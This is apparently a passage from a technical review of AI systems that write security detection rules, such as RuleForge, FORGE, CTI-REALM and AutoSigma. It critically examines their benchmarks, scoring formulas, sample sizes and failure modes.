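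Amazon Science restates this as rules produced "336% faster", which suggests that the time per rule was measured, but the paper contains no such measurement. The comparison also leaves out how many people wrote rules by hand and how many hours engineers spent reviewing RuleForge's output. Amazon Science says analysts moved from writing rules to reviewing them, so some of the people in the comparison may have had less time to write.

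The paper omits the absolute numbers to avoid revealing which attacks AWS can detect. It is also unclear whether a rule counts when RuleForge submits it for review or only after an engineer accepts it. Either way, the figure does not measure how many attacks the rules caught.

Amazon limited the number of flaws that RuleForge processed so that the reviewers could keep up. RuleForge could probably have written more rules, but the extra ones would have had to wait for review unless there were more reviewers or a higher share of the rules were good.

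### Rules without an example attack

Garg and colleagues tested whether RuleForge could work without templates by giving it ten ordinary vulnerability descriptions: eight NVD entries, one GitHub advisory and one blog post. Such descriptions often contain no example attack, and text copied from a web page may include menus and unrelated links. The researchers adjusted the prompts and allowed the model to refuse if it lacked enough information.

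The model wrote eight rules. Human reviewers considered four of them suitable, meaning that a rule needed only minor changes or was acceptable with low confidence. By this fairly lenient standard, the model succeeded on 40% of the descriptions.

The trial doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from the missing examples, because the researchers did not run the same ten flaws with templates. The effect of leaving out the examples probably depends on what the description says. The CVE record for the Jira plug-in names the vulnerable value and the last part of the address, `snjFooterNavigationConfig`. A model would only have to work out the beginning of the address, which it might know from other Jira plug-ins. A model given only the advisory for CVE-2021-32648, from the first section, would have to guess what the crafted request looks like.

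A missing example also weakens the synthetic test. RuleForge normally bases its test requests on the example attack, so without one, the model has to invent both the rule and the attacks that test it. If the model misunderstands the flaw, it may make the same mistake in both, and the rule will then pass.

### Flaws that web requests do not reveal

The most common reason for rejecting a rule in this trial was that no rule for web requests could have detected the attack effectively. Some flaws don't involve web requests at all. For example, KNighter found a missing `NULL` check that makes a Qualcomm audio driver crash when memory runs out.

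Other attacks use requests that look normal. Suppose a shop's website shows an invoice to any logged-in user who requests it by number, without checking whose invoice it is. An attacker's request for another customer's invoice can be identical to that customer's own request except for the login details. To distinguish the two, a rule would need information from the shop's database about who owns the invoice.

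The model should have refused to write rules for undetectable flaws. It correctly refused when the researchers gave it deliberately incomplete descriptions, but refusing when the description is complete requires judging that more information about the flaw wouldn't help.

Some of these attacks leave traces in other records, such as the commands that a server runs. Garg and colleagues therefore tried an agent that chooses between rule generators for web requests, server processes and cloud activity. It chose the web generator for a web flaw and stopped when a document contained no flaw. When one generator failed, it tried the others and then referred the case to a person. But all the generators were mocks that imitated RuleForge's responses, so the experiment tested only how the agent chose between them. CTI-REALM comes closer to testing whether a model can write the other kinds of rule.

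### Intruder's experiment with templates

RuleForge can cover more flaws if more of them have templates, and models can help write those templates. Chaddha's *From CVE to Template* describes ProjectDiscovery's work on using AI to generate templates for new CVEs. The security company Intruder cites this work as an inspiration for its own experiment, which Marr describes in *How We’re Using AI to Write Vulnerability Checks*. Intruder sells vulnerability scanning and uses Nuclei in its product, so it has an interest in making its methods look good, but much of Marr's account concerns what went wrong.

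The engineers first asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for complete templates. All three had the same problems. Their templates used Nuclei functions that don't exist, failed Nuclei's format check or had matchers that didn't reliably identify the flaw. The Clang checkers and CodeQL queries in earlier sections had similar invented names.

The engineers then switched to the coding agent in Cursor, a code editor. They gave it written rules for the process and a searchable collection of good templates. The agent's templates became more accurate and consistent, but it usually needed further instructions before a template was good enough. Intruder gave up on full automation and now uses the agent to help its engineers work faster. An engineer specifies which pages to request, what kind of matcher to use and which data to extract.

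In Marr's main example, the agent wrote a template that finds Elasticsearch databases open to anyone on the internet. An existing public template didn't reliably cover databases with no protection. The engineers described the task in a few sentences and gave the agent a list of test servers, including one they knew was exposed and one that was not. The agent examined the servers' replies, wrote a template and tested it on both kinds of server. The finished template lists the database's contents and sends further requests to confirm that an outsider can read the data.

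This test uses both vulnerable and safe running systems, but it depended on engineers who knew which was which. Marr considers the shortage of such systems the main obstacle to automating more of the work. For a new flaw, someone first has to find or build a vulnerable system and a safe one.

Most of the remaining errors were in the matchers. One template for an exposed administration page had matchers too weak to rule out other products. An engineer fixed this by adding the page's favicon, the small image in a browser tab, to the matchers, because it was unique to that product. The agent also tended to read only the beginning of a page to save tokens, so it missed text further down that would have identified the product.

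Marr reports that the process saves a lot of time, especially for simple templates that find exposed administration pages, but gives no success rates or timings. The account is useful evidence of the kinds of error models make with templates, but not of how often they make them.

### FORGE: rules from recorded attacks

FORGE (Shaikh, 2026), a system from the software company Dynatrace, avoids the shortage of examples by recording its own. It builds a small web application around a vulnerable software package and attacks the application in an isolated environment. A model then uses the recorded activity to write detection rules for Snort, which inspects network traffic, and in Sigma, a common format for log rules.

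The records come from OpenTelemetry, a standard way of recording what software does, and include each web request, command, file access and reply during the attack. FORGE also gives the model existing rules for the same type of weakness as a guide, and adds new rules to this collection as it works through more flaws. It writes rules only if the attack at least triggers the flaw.

Shaikh ran FORGE on 603 CVEs, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the agents. The whole process cost an average of $1.50 per CVE. The attack triggered the flaw in 409 cases, and FORGE wrote rules for 380 of these, about two per flaw. In most of the cases without rules, FORGE had failed to build or start a working application.

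Shaikh measured the rules' grounding and the number of false alarms they raised on harmless traffic. Grounding is the share of a rule's values, such as addresses, commands and file names, that appear word for word in the records. A low share would suggest that the model invented details.

Rules from attacks that did real damage, such as exposing data, did not have significantly higher grounding than rules from attacks that only triggered the flaw. Shaikh then counted grounded values per record and found 0.307 for the more damaging attacks and 0.175 for the others (*p* = 0.035). Shaikh concludes that more damaging attacks lead to better rules.

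The adjustment for the number of records undermines this conclusion. The shallower attacks took more steps, so they left an average of 17.0 records each, compared with 7.1 for the deeper ones. Dividing by the number of records would therefore favour the deeper attacks by a factor of roughly 2.4 even if the rules for both contained the same number of grounded values. The reported advantage is only a factor of about 1.75.

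The false-alarm test ran 392 Snort rules against 1,000 invented harmless requests, and 93.4% of the rules matched none of them. The share was slightly lower for rules from deeper attacks (92.9%) than for the others (95.6%). Most of the rules that raised false alarms were for missing permission checks or cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site. In both cases, the attack can look the same as a legitimate request, as with the invoice in the earlier example.

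There was no corresponding test of whether the rules detect attacks. A rule that never matches anything would raise no false alarms, so the 93.4% can't be read as a success rate. Shaikh acknowledges that neither measure shows how well the rules detect attacks, and that testing that would require replaying attacks through a monitoring system.

High grounding could even be a disadvantage. A rule that copies an entire recorded request is perfectly grounded, but it may miss the same attack with a different file name, as Rule A in the first section missed the variant. FORGE's applications contain the real vulnerable package, but a model designs the rest, including the addresses the attack uses. Other programs with the same package will usually have different addresses, so a rule tied to the test application's address would also miss attacks on them.

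## CTI-REALM: log-search rules from threat reports

Microsoft's benchmark CTI-REALM tests whether rules detect attacks, which Shaikh's evaluation of FORGE does not. Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026) carried out attacks on real systems, saved the logs and asked AI agents to write searches that would find the attacks.

The agents start from threat reports, also known as cyber threat intelligence (CTI). The attacks in these reports may involve no software flaw. Many attackers misuse ordinary programs that came with the computer, so there is no patch to learn from.

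### Reports, attacks and logs

The researchers began with 37 public reports and detection references from Microsoft Security, Datadog Security Labs, Palo Alto Networks and Splunk. They chose attacks they could reproduce accurately and ran them on Linux computers, Microsoft's Azure cloud and Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS), which manages software packaged in containers. The logs cover one to three days and include harmless activity.

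The full benchmark has 50 tasks, of which 25 are on Linux, 17 on AKS and 8 in the cloud. In each task, the agent receives a short objective and has up to 70 messages to meet it. It can search the threat reports, a collection of existing rules and MITRE ATT&CK (a public catalogue of attackers' techniques), and it can inspect and search 12 tables of logs. It must submit a Sigma rule and a working KQL query.

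Sigma, the format that FORGE uses for log rules, isn't tied to any one product. A converter translates each rule into the search language of the system that holds the logs. This simple rule finds every use of the Linux program `at`:

```yaml
logsource:
  product: linux
  category: process_creation
detection:
  selection:
    Image|endswith: '/at'
  condition: selection
```

KQL (Kusto Query Language) is the search language of several Microsoft products, including its security monitoring service, Sentinel. A KQL query names a table and filters its rows. The same search looks like this:

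```
DeviceProcessEvents
| where FolderPath endswith "/at"
```

### One task, from report to score

In the paper's worked example, the objective is to write a rule that detects people scheduling tasks with `at`, a program that runs a command at a later time. An attacker can use `at` to restart malicious software after a defender has stopped it. The rule should look for shell commands piped to `at`. A pipe, written as a vertical bar, passes one program's output to another.

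Claude Opus 4.6 first looked up the technique in ATT&CK, which lists scheduled tasks as T1053. The first reports it opened were about a different scheduling program, but it then found one about `at` from Elastic Security Labs, which is not among the four publishers that the researchers name as sources. It also found an existing Sigma rule for `at`. After several searches of the logs, it found the attack, which had the form `echo 'command' | at now + 3 minutes`. It also found two other ways of using `at`, one of which reads the commands from a file.

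The agent's final query returned ten rows. Chakraborty and colleagues scored the attempt on five components:

| Component | Weight | What earns the points | Points in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report analysis | 0.125 | finding a relevant report and explaining its relevance | 1.12 of 1.25 |
| Threat context | 0.075 | naming the right ATT&CK techniques | 0.75 of 0.75 |
| Data exploration | 0.10 | looking in the right log tables | 1.00 of 1.00 |
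| Query execution | 0.05 | running at least two successful queries | 0.50 of 0.50 |
| Detection quality | 0.65 | the KQL query's F1 score and a grade for the Sigma rule | 2.65 of 6.50 |

If *r*<sub>0</sub> to *r*<sub>4</sub> are the scores for these components, each between 0 and 1, the total is

score = 0.125*r*<sub>0</sub> + 0.075*r*<sub>1</sub> + 0.10*r*<sub>2</sub> + 0.05*r*<sub>3</sub> + 0.65*r*<sub>4</sub>.

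The points in the example add up to 6.02 out of 10, but the published total is 5.52, or 0.552. The difference is exactly the 0.50 for query execution, so either the agent didn't earn those points or the total leaves them out.

CTI-REALM scores threat context and data exploration by Jaccard similarity, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across them. If the answer key lists one table and the agent looks at that table and one other, it scores 1/2. An agent therefore loses points for looking at other tables before settling on the right one.

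### How the researchers grade the query and the rule

Chakraborty and colleagues calculate F1 by comparing each row that the query returns with patterns in the answer key. A row is correct if it matches every pattern. In a task about stealing clipboard contents, for example, the program must be `wl-paste`, `xclip` or `xsel`, and a shell must have started it. A harmless use of `xclip` that fits the patterns would therefore also count as a correct alert.

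In the `at` example, the F1 was only 0.35. The counts are not public, but if three of the ten rows were correct and the query missed four others, F1 would be 6 / (6 + 7 + 4) = 0.35. The query has three alternative conditions, and the last one accepts any use of `at`, like the simple search above. The answer key also requires a piped command, so this condition probably returned rows that counted as false alarms. Some of them may have been the other uses of `at` that the agent had noticed.

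CTI-REALM describes computing precision, recall and F1 "across all returned rows", but doesn't explain how it counts the attack rows that the query missed, a count needed to calculate recall. The agent develops its query on the same logs used to grade it, so a high F1 doesn't show that the query would find the attack on another network.

GPT-5 mini grades the Sigma rule by reading it. Syntax counts for a quarter of the grade and specificity for the rest. A rule that flags any use of PowerShell, a common Windows administration tool, would get about 0.2 for specificity. The Sigma rule in the example got 0.61 overall. Judging from the points for detection quality, F1 counts for roughly three quarters of that score and the Sigma grade for the rest.

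The scoring never runs the Sigma rule. In the example, the rule requires the program to be `at` and the command line to contain one of three pieces of text, while `at` alone is enough to match the query. The F1 score is therefore weak evidence of how the Sigma rule would perform.

Inspect Evals' *CTI-REALM*, the documentation for the benchmark's public version, compares the judge with human graders on 20 answers from OpenAI's o3. The judge's Sigma grades correlated well with the human grades (0.87). Its grades for report analysis correlated less well (0.48) and were about 0.10 too low on average, but that component has a small weight, so the error changes the total by only about 0.013.

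### Results for 16 configurations

The researchers tested 16 configurations, including three versions of GPT-5 that each ran at low, medium and high reasoning effort. This setting controls how much text the model can generate to reason before it acts. The last two columns split each score into points for the first four components and points for detection quality.

| Configuration | Score | 95% interval | First four (max. 0.35) | Detection quality (max. 0.65) |
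|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 0.637 | 0.562–0.712 | 0.266 | 0.372 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.624 | 0.556–0.692 | 0.287 | 0.337 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.521–0.653 | 0.278 | 0.310 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 0.572 | 0.504–0.640 | 0.235 | 0.337 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 0.572 | 0.506–0.637 | 0.226 | 0.346 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 0.563 | 0.497–0.629 | 0.230 | 0.333 |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 0.551 | 0.478–0.625 | 0.232 | 0.319 |
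| GPT-5 (low) | 0.541 | 0.478–0.605 | 0.204 | 0.337 |
| GPT-5.1 (medium) | 0.513 | 0.453–0.574 | 0.244 | 0.269 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 0.495 | 0.420–0.570 | 0.238 | 0.256 |
| GPT-5.2 (low) | 0.490 | 0.440–0.540 | 0.221 | 0.269 |
| o3 | 0.471 | 0.414–0.527 | 0.204 | 0.267 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.451 | 0.392–0.509 | 0.188 | 0.263 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.419 | 0.371–0.466 | 0.193 | 0.225 |
| GPT-5.1 (low) | 0.373 | 0.331–0.415 | 0.194 | 0.179 |
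| o4-mini | 0.360 | 0.312–0.408 | 0.167 | 0.193 |

Anthropic's Claude models have the three highest totals, but not the three highest scores for detection quality. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 (medium) have the same detection quality score, so their totals differ only because of the earlier steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is third overall and eighth for detection quality. The last column is the relevant one for a security team that only wants a good rule.

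Many of the differences could also be due to chance. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 overlaps with those of the next nine configurations. Overlap alone doesn't prove that two models are equally good, so the researchers tested all 120 pairs. At the usual 5% threshold, 71 pairs differed significantly, but about six of the 120 tests would pass that threshold by chance even if all the models were equally good. After a correction for the number of tests, 34 pairs still differed significantly. In an earlier run, reported in the *CTI-REALM Transparency Document*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.590 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.589.

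Chakraborty and colleagues report that medium reasoning effort beat high effort in all three versions of GPT-5, and suggest that the models may overthink. The differences are 0.009, 0.019 and 0.020, all smaller than the standard error of a single score (about 0.03). Low effort scored clearly lower for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

The researchers also ran five of the configurations three times on a subset of 25 tasks. The Claude models sometimes scored zero, while GPT-5 (medium) never scored below 0.24. They take this as a sign that Claude follows riskier strategies. However, a zero means the agent earned no credit even for finding a relevant report or opening the right table. The zeros are at least as likely to come from unreadable answers, since the scoring program in Inspect Evals gives zero for every component when it can't parse the agent's final output.

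### Average scores are not success rates

The average score across all 16 configurations was 0.585 on Linux, 0.517 on AKS and 0.282 in the cloud. All eight cloud tasks are rated hard, whereas many Linux tasks involve a single step. In one cloud task, an administrator creates a restricted group of accounts and then adds members to it, so the agent has to connect two events. The gap therefore reflects the difficulty of the tasks as well as the platform.

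*How AI Agents Are Turning Threat Intelligence Into Validated Detections* (adityakumar60, 2026), a post on a Microsoft community blog, describes these averages as "success rates" above 50% on Linux and AKS and of 28% in the cloud. This is a mistake, because CTI-REALM gives partial credit and doesn't define a passing score. An agent that solves three of ten tasks perfectly and scores zero on the rest averages 0.30. So does an agent that scores 0.30 on every task for finding reports and tables but never writes a useful rule, although its success rate is zero. The first four components are together worth up to 0.35, so an agent could average 0.282 in the cloud without writing a rule that worked.

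A success rate requires a pass-or-fail test for each attempt. *RulePilot* (2025) runs each rule as a search in Splunk, a system for storing and searching logs, and counts a success only if the search retrieves the logs expected from a simulated attack.

The same confusion affects a later result. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* reports a "success rate" of 72.1% on CTI-REALM for a system that coordinates several AI agents, but AgentPedia, a website about AI agents, points out that the announcement's chart labels the same number as a score. The chart gives 68.5 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 67.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Claude Mythos Preview figure matches the 0.685 at the top of the range in Microsoft's *CTI-REALM*, the blog post that announced the benchmark. Microsoft later updated the post with a test of an early version of that model.

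These scores suggest that newer systems do better than the original 16 configurations, but they don't establish how the three rank. Sakana AI gives no margin of error, and its system's lead of 0.036 over Claude Mythos Preview is about one standard error in the original tests. The company also doesn't say whether its system kept to the 70-message limit or how many models the system used for each task.

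### How much the threat reports help

CTI-REALM is meant to test whether an agent can turn a threat report into a rule. To check whether the reports matter, Chakraborty and colleagues removed the tools for finding and reading them and repeated the 25-task test with five configurations. All five scores fell, by 0.077 to 0.150. They conclude that the reports are "essential for producing high-quality detections".

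Much of that fall was inevitable. An agent that can't open any reports scores zero for report analysis, however good its rule is. The published differences make it possible to estimate how much each component contributed:

| Configuration | Total fall | From report analysis | From detection quality | From the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
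| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.1 (medium) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

A negative number means the agent did better without the reports, and some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. The automatic loss in report analysis is the largest part of the drop in every configuration. Detection quality fell in all five, but only by 0.01 to 0.07 on its own scale from 0 to 1, so the reports probably help a little. The researchers give no margins of error for these differences. Microsoft writes that removing the tools affected the quality of the final rule more than the intermediate steps, which is true only if report analysis doesn't count as a step.

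The effect may be small partly because the objective already contains much of what the agent needs. In the scheduled-task example, it includes the program's name and an instruction to look for shell commands piped to it, the two things the answer key checks. The objective for the cloud task likewise describes both events and their order. Without the reports, the agent still has the logs, the ATT&CK catalogue and the existing Sigma rules.

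The experiment therefore measures what a report adds to a detailed objective. A vaguer objective, such as detecting the attack described in a particular report, would better test whether agents can learn from the report.

### Written guidance for a smaller model

In another experiment on the 25 tasks, the researchers gave GPT-5 mini three files of advice written by people. The files listed steps to follow, explained the tools and contained templates for rules and queries. The model's average score rose from 0.371 to 0.432, which closed a third of the gap to GPT-5 (medium), which scored 0.556. The researchers did not give GPT-5 the same files, so the gap might have stayed the same if both models had received them.

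Better detection quality added 0.036 to the total score, more than half of the gain. The templates may have helped most with this, though the researchers didn't test the files separately. Microsoft attributes the gain mainly to better identification of attackers' techniques. The score for that component doubled, from 0.22 to 0.44, but added only about 0.017 to the total because the component has a low weight.

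The score for query execution stayed at 0.12, and Chakraborty and colleagues infer that writing queries is an inherent ability that models can't gain from advice. But this component records only whether an agent ran at least two successful queries, so an agent that writes a perfect query on its first attempt and stops gets zero. In the main test, GPT-5 (low) scored 0.22 on it and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.92, yet their detection quality was the same.

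### A comparison with human-written rules

Nobody has reported how well a human analyst would do on CTI-REALM, so it is hard to say whether 0.637 is a good score. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's rules directly with rules written by people. The researchers work for Sublime Security, an email security company, and tested the company's own system, ADÉ (Automated Detection Engineer).

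The researchers removed one human-written rule at a time from the material available to ADÉ. They then gave ADÉ a single malicious email that the missing rule would have caught and asked it to write a new rule. They ran both rules on about 45,000 emails from a 14-day period. Experts had labelled the relevant emails, so the researchers could count correct alerts and false alarms.

Their score for a rule is the average of two shares. One is the rule's precision, and the other is the share of its alerts that are correct and that no other rule in the company's collection raised. Four of the rules show how the results vary:

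| Target of the rule | Human: correct / false | ADÉ: correct / false | Human score | ADÉ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake voicemail notices | 304 / 40 | 6 / 0 | 0.826 | 0.917 |
| Fraud with a mismatched reply address | 1,557 / 1 | 35 / 0 | 0.754 | 0.557 |
| Scripts hidden in image files | 276 / 0 | 239 / 0 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Fake messages from Coinbase | 33 / 2 | 116 / 16 | 0.914 | 0.723 |
| **All 11 rules (total alerts, mean score)** | **3,345 / 66** | **740 / 16** | **0.863** | **0.828** |

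ADÉ's rules raised 22% as many correct alerts as the human rules, with almost the same precision (about 98% for both). ADÉ's average score is still close to the human one because the score doesn't count missed emails. In the clearest example, ADÉ's voicemail rule scored higher than the human version even though it found only 6 malicious emails and the human version found 304.

Bertiger and colleagues call the comparison "apples to oranges", because the human authors had many examples and wanted to catch a broad type of attack, while ADÉ received one email. Its narrow rules resemble those that KNighter wrote from single patches. The results cover only 11 of the 18 or more rules that the paper lists as tested.

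The researchers also measured brittleness, meaning how easily an attacker could avoid a rule by making small changes. ADÉ's rules scored about the same as the human ones. But the measure is based on how a rule is written, penalising exact matches on details such as web addresses and rewarding conditions based on behaviour. Bertiger and colleagues plan to test the rules on altered versions of the emails but have not yet done so.

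### Sigma rules without attack logs

*From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, August 2026) presents AutoSigma, which takes a whole threat report and writes a separate Sigma rule for each step of the attack.

AutoSigma first extracts details such as the attacker's name, the malware and any CVE numbers. It adds information from ATT&CK and the public record of each flaw, then divides the attack into steps. For each step, it searches SigmaHQ, a public collection of more than 3,600 rules, for similar rules and has a model adapt them. A second model criticises the draft and the first revises it, for up to five rounds.

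The researchers compared AutoSigma with an earlier system, LLMCloudHunter, on 20 articles about cloud attacks that already had human-written rules. With an OpenAI model, AutoSigma wrote an average of 21 rules per article, compared with 8 for LLMCloudHunter. It fully reproduced the logic of 83% of the human rules, compared with LLMCloudHunter's 74%, and all of its rules were valid, compared with 94%.

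A rule counts as valid here if a standard tool could convert it into a search. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues write that a valid rule should also detect at least one malicious event, but the check they describe only covers the conversion. When AutoSigma used the language model Llama 3.3 on reports about the hacking group APT41, the second model's criticism raised the share of valid rules from 85% to 100%. This shows that the criticism removes format errors, but not that it improves detection.

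Another measure, BERTScore, uses a language model to estimate how similar two texts are in meaning. AutoSigma's rules scored about 0.76 against the APT41 reports, and rules from ChatGPT without the extra steps scored 0.72. These scores are weak evidence of quality, because changing "and" to "or" in a rule's condition would barely affect the score but could make the rule flag a lot of harmless activity.

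With the OpenAI model, AutoSigma's rules for the five APT41 reports also named 37 techniques that the reports did not mention. The researchers count these as useful additions inferred from outside knowledge. Some may be, but others could be mistakes. Finding out would require running the rules on logs from a matching attack.

*Sigma-Hunter* (2026) gives a further reason not to rely on format checks. In its test of 188 rule-writing tasks, several models wrote valid rules and nearly always chose the right type of log, but their detection logic differed considerably. One task involved using `curl.exe`, a data transfer program, to read a local file through an address beginning with `file:///`. A useful rule must match both the program and the start of the address, because a rule that matched only `curl.exe` would flag every ordinary download made with it.

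## How the evaluations compare and how the tools fail

All five evaluations start from public descriptions of flaws or attacks but measure different things. The last column of this table matters because a tool that contains a model costs more to run and can give different answers about the same code.

| System | Input | Output | Main grading test | Headline result | Model in the finished tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
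| KNighter | a Linux kernel patch and the functions it changed | a checker for the Clang Static Analyzer | more warnings before the patch than after it, and fewer than 50 after it | valid checkers for 39 of 61 patches (64%) | no, but a model sorts the reports |
| QLCoder | a CVE description, the patch and both versions of a Java project | a CodeQL query | a reported path through the patched code before the fix and none after it | successful queries for 94 of 176 flaws (53.4%) | no |
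| BugStone-E2E | CVE records and their fixing commits | 1,033 search rules | runtime tests of the findings | runtime evidence for 644 of 2,933 findings (22%) | yes |
| RuleForge | a Nuclei template | a rule for web traffic | invented requests, a model judge, real traffic and human review | 67% fewer bad rules with the judge than without it, on 50 flaws | no |
| CTI-REALM | an objective, threat reports and logs | a KQL query and a Sigma rule | F1 on recorded attacks, a model judge's grade and credit for earlier steps | best average score of 0.637 out of 1 | no |

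### Why the headline figures can't be ranked

KNighter's and QLCoder's percentages are shares of flaws for which the model wrote an acceptable tool. BugStone-E2E's 22% is a share of findings, so it would rise if the inspecting model reported fewer doubtful findings, even if the rules stayed the same. RuleForge's 67% comes from comparing two versions of one system, and CTI-REALM's 0.637 is an average that includes partial credit.

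KNighter and QLCoder look comparable, since both run a tool on code from before and after a fix. But they have different pass marks, and neither is always the stricter. Suppose that three invented tools give these numbers of warnings:

| | All warnings (before / after) | Warnings in the patched code (before / after) | KNighter's test | QLCoder's test | Strict two-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
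| Tool 1 | 12 / 11 | 2 / 1 | pass | fail | fail |
| Tool 2 | 60 / 59 | 1 / 0 | fail | pass | fail |
| Tool 3 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | pass | pass | pass |

KNighter counts every warning in the affected files, so Tool 1 passes even though it still flags the repaired code. QLCoder checks only the patched code, so Tool 2 passes despite 59 warnings elsewhere. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions allow false alarms. They considered adding a condition on precision but thought it might complicate the search.

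The researchers also dropped many flaws before calculating any scores, which can greatly affect the percentages. Wang and colleagues could use only 176 of 211 flaws, and if the other 35 counted as failures, QLCoder's success rate would be 45%. BugStone-E2E started from 19,325 severe flaws, of which only 2,662 (14%) provided evidence for a rule. These lower figures aren't fairer measures of the model, because some old Java projects no longer build and many of BugStone-E2E's records had no identifiable open-source project.

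Chance affects the results at different points too. A second attempt at writing a KNighter checker could produce a different one, but a finished checker gives the same warnings each time it scans the same code. With BugStone-E2E, the verdicts can also change from one scan to the next. In the ten scans of Pillow, the inspecting model gave the same verdict every time on 93.1% of the calls.

Wu and colleagues report that a finding was more likely to recur across scans if the model had reached more than one "faulty" verdict on the same location within a single scan. Of these findings, 73.0% appeared in all ten scans, compared with 15.8% of findings that rested on one verdict.

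### How much the sample sizes matter

A 95% interval gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably consistent with a result. For a success rate *p* in *n* cases, a common formula is the Wilson interval, where *z* = 1.96:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

QLCoder succeeded on 94 of 176 flaws, so *p* = 0.534 and the interval is (0.545 ± 0.075) / 1.022, or about 46% to 61%. In RuleForge's trial without templates, the model wrote suitable rules for 4 of 10 flaws, which gives an interval of (0.592 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or about 17% to 69%. This trial is therefore too small to show whether the method usually fails or works about two times in three.

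KNighter's 39 of 61 (64%) has a confidence interval of about 51% to 75%, which overlaps with QLCoder's. Even if both systems had been tested in the same way on the same kind of flaw, the difference between 64% and QLCoder's 53% could easily be due to chance.

The comparison on the encryption library wolfSSL shows how a small sample can hide differences between detectors. Wu and colleagues first used nine flaws that Anthropic had disclosed. Each flaw accounted for 11 percentage points of the score, and they concluded that nine cases could not separate a detector that finds 40% of flaws from one that finds 55%. They therefore used the release notes of the next three versions to expand the set to 64 flaws. To score the larger set, they compared file and function names automatically, a method that had agreed with human judgment on 59 of 63 earlier decisions.

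Anthropic's scanner had found none of the original nine flaws, but it matched 15 of the 64 (23%). The 95% interval for zero out of nine extends to about 30%, so the first result did not rule out a rate of 23%.

All these intervals assume the flaws are a random sample of the ones that matter. None of the five evaluations drew its cases that way, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Where the tools fail

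| Failure | Example | Test that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The model misunderstands the flaw | an early QLCoder query for AntiSamy treated `assertTrue`, a function for automated tests, as a step that makes data safe | the two-sided test |
| The code does not compile | Gemini-2-flash wrote checkers that called analyser functions that do not exist | compilation |
| The rule fits only the original patch | QLCoder's query for DJL only considers classes named `TarUtils` or `ZipUtils` | variants that the model has not seen |
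| The rule detects the fix | QLCoder's query for Apache InLong warns if a class lacks the method that the patch added | a safe version with a different repair |
| The rule flags safe code | a KNighter checker flagged a pointer that always receives a value before the function returns | safe code that resembles the flaw, or a search of new code with human review |
| The flaw is invisible in the data searched | four of the wolfSSL flaws are in assembly code and a header file that none of the compared scanners could read | known flaws that played no part in building the tool |

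The two-sided test catches many misunderstandings, but it doesn't identify the cause. Most of KNighter's failed checkers that compiled gave no warning on either version. This can happen because a checker looks for the wrong mistake, or for the right one under the wrong function name.

More detailed results can help with revision. Wang and colleagues sorted the failed queries of other coding agents into four groups: those that did not compile, reached none of the patched methods, reached the right file but not the vulnerable method, or still flagged the fixed version. These groups show how close a query came to working, but someone still has to read it to find out what went wrong.

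A rule that fits only the original patch can pass the two-sided test but miss variants. A rule that detects the fix can pass too, and may also raise false alarms on safe code.

Invisible flaws are the hardest to grade, because the right answer may be to write no rule. An evaluation that gives credit only for finished rules rewards a model for writing one anyway. Evaluators could include some flaws that no rule could detect in the available data and give credit for refusing. In RuleForge's trial without templates, allowing refusals was not enough to prevent rules for such flaws.

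### Repeated attempts at a weak test

A bad rule is more likely to pass a weak test if the system can try many times. Suppose that a bad rule has a one in ten chance of passing. The probability that at least one of 25 independent bad rules passes is

1 − 0.9²⁵ = 1 − 0.072 = 0.928, or about 93%.

RuleForge allows 25 attempts per flaw. With ten attempts, the limit for both KNighter and QLCoder, the probability would be 65%.

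The one-in-ten figure is invented, but RuleForge's test on synthetic requests is lenient enough to make it plausible. A rule that classified requests by coin toss would have a 5.5% chance ((45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024) of getting at least eight of the ten right and so passing. Among 25 such rules, the chance of at least one passing would be about 75%. Requiring all ten to be right would cut that chance to 2.4%, but it would also reject more good rules, because some of the labels may be wrong, which Garg and colleagues allow for.

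Real attempts aren't independent. Feedback can lead the model towards a better rule, or only towards one that fits the test. Candidates from the same model may also share a mistake, in which case 25 attempts are little more likely than one to produce a lucky pass.

RuleForge can still reject a rule that passed by luck, either when it checks real traffic or when an engineer reviews the rule. QLCoder has no later check, so every query that passes counts toward its success rate, even if it passed by luck.

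### Rare false alarms in heavy traffic

RuleForge runs rules over as many as five billion traffic records a month. A rule that wrongly flags one harmless request in a million sounds very accurate, but in five billion requests it would raise

5,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 5,000 false alarms.

If the same traffic contained 500 real attacks and the rule caught them all, its precision would be 500 / 5,500, or 9%.

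A small test can't reliably detect such a rare error. Shaikh's evaluation of FORGE used 1,000 harmless requests, and a rule with this error rate would have a 99.9% chance of raising no false alarms on them. As a rule of thumb, when a tool raises no false alarms in *n* harmless cases, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 1,000 requests that is 0.3%, which would mean 15 million false alarms in five billion. To show that the rate is below one in a million, an evaluator would need about three million harmless requests without a false alarm.

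Real traffic is therefore a much better test of precision than invented requests. If the 5,000 false alarms came from more than 500 addresses, RuleForge would reject the rule as too broad. But RuleForge doesn't apply this check to rules that inspect the request body, so a reviewer would have to notice the problem by reading them.

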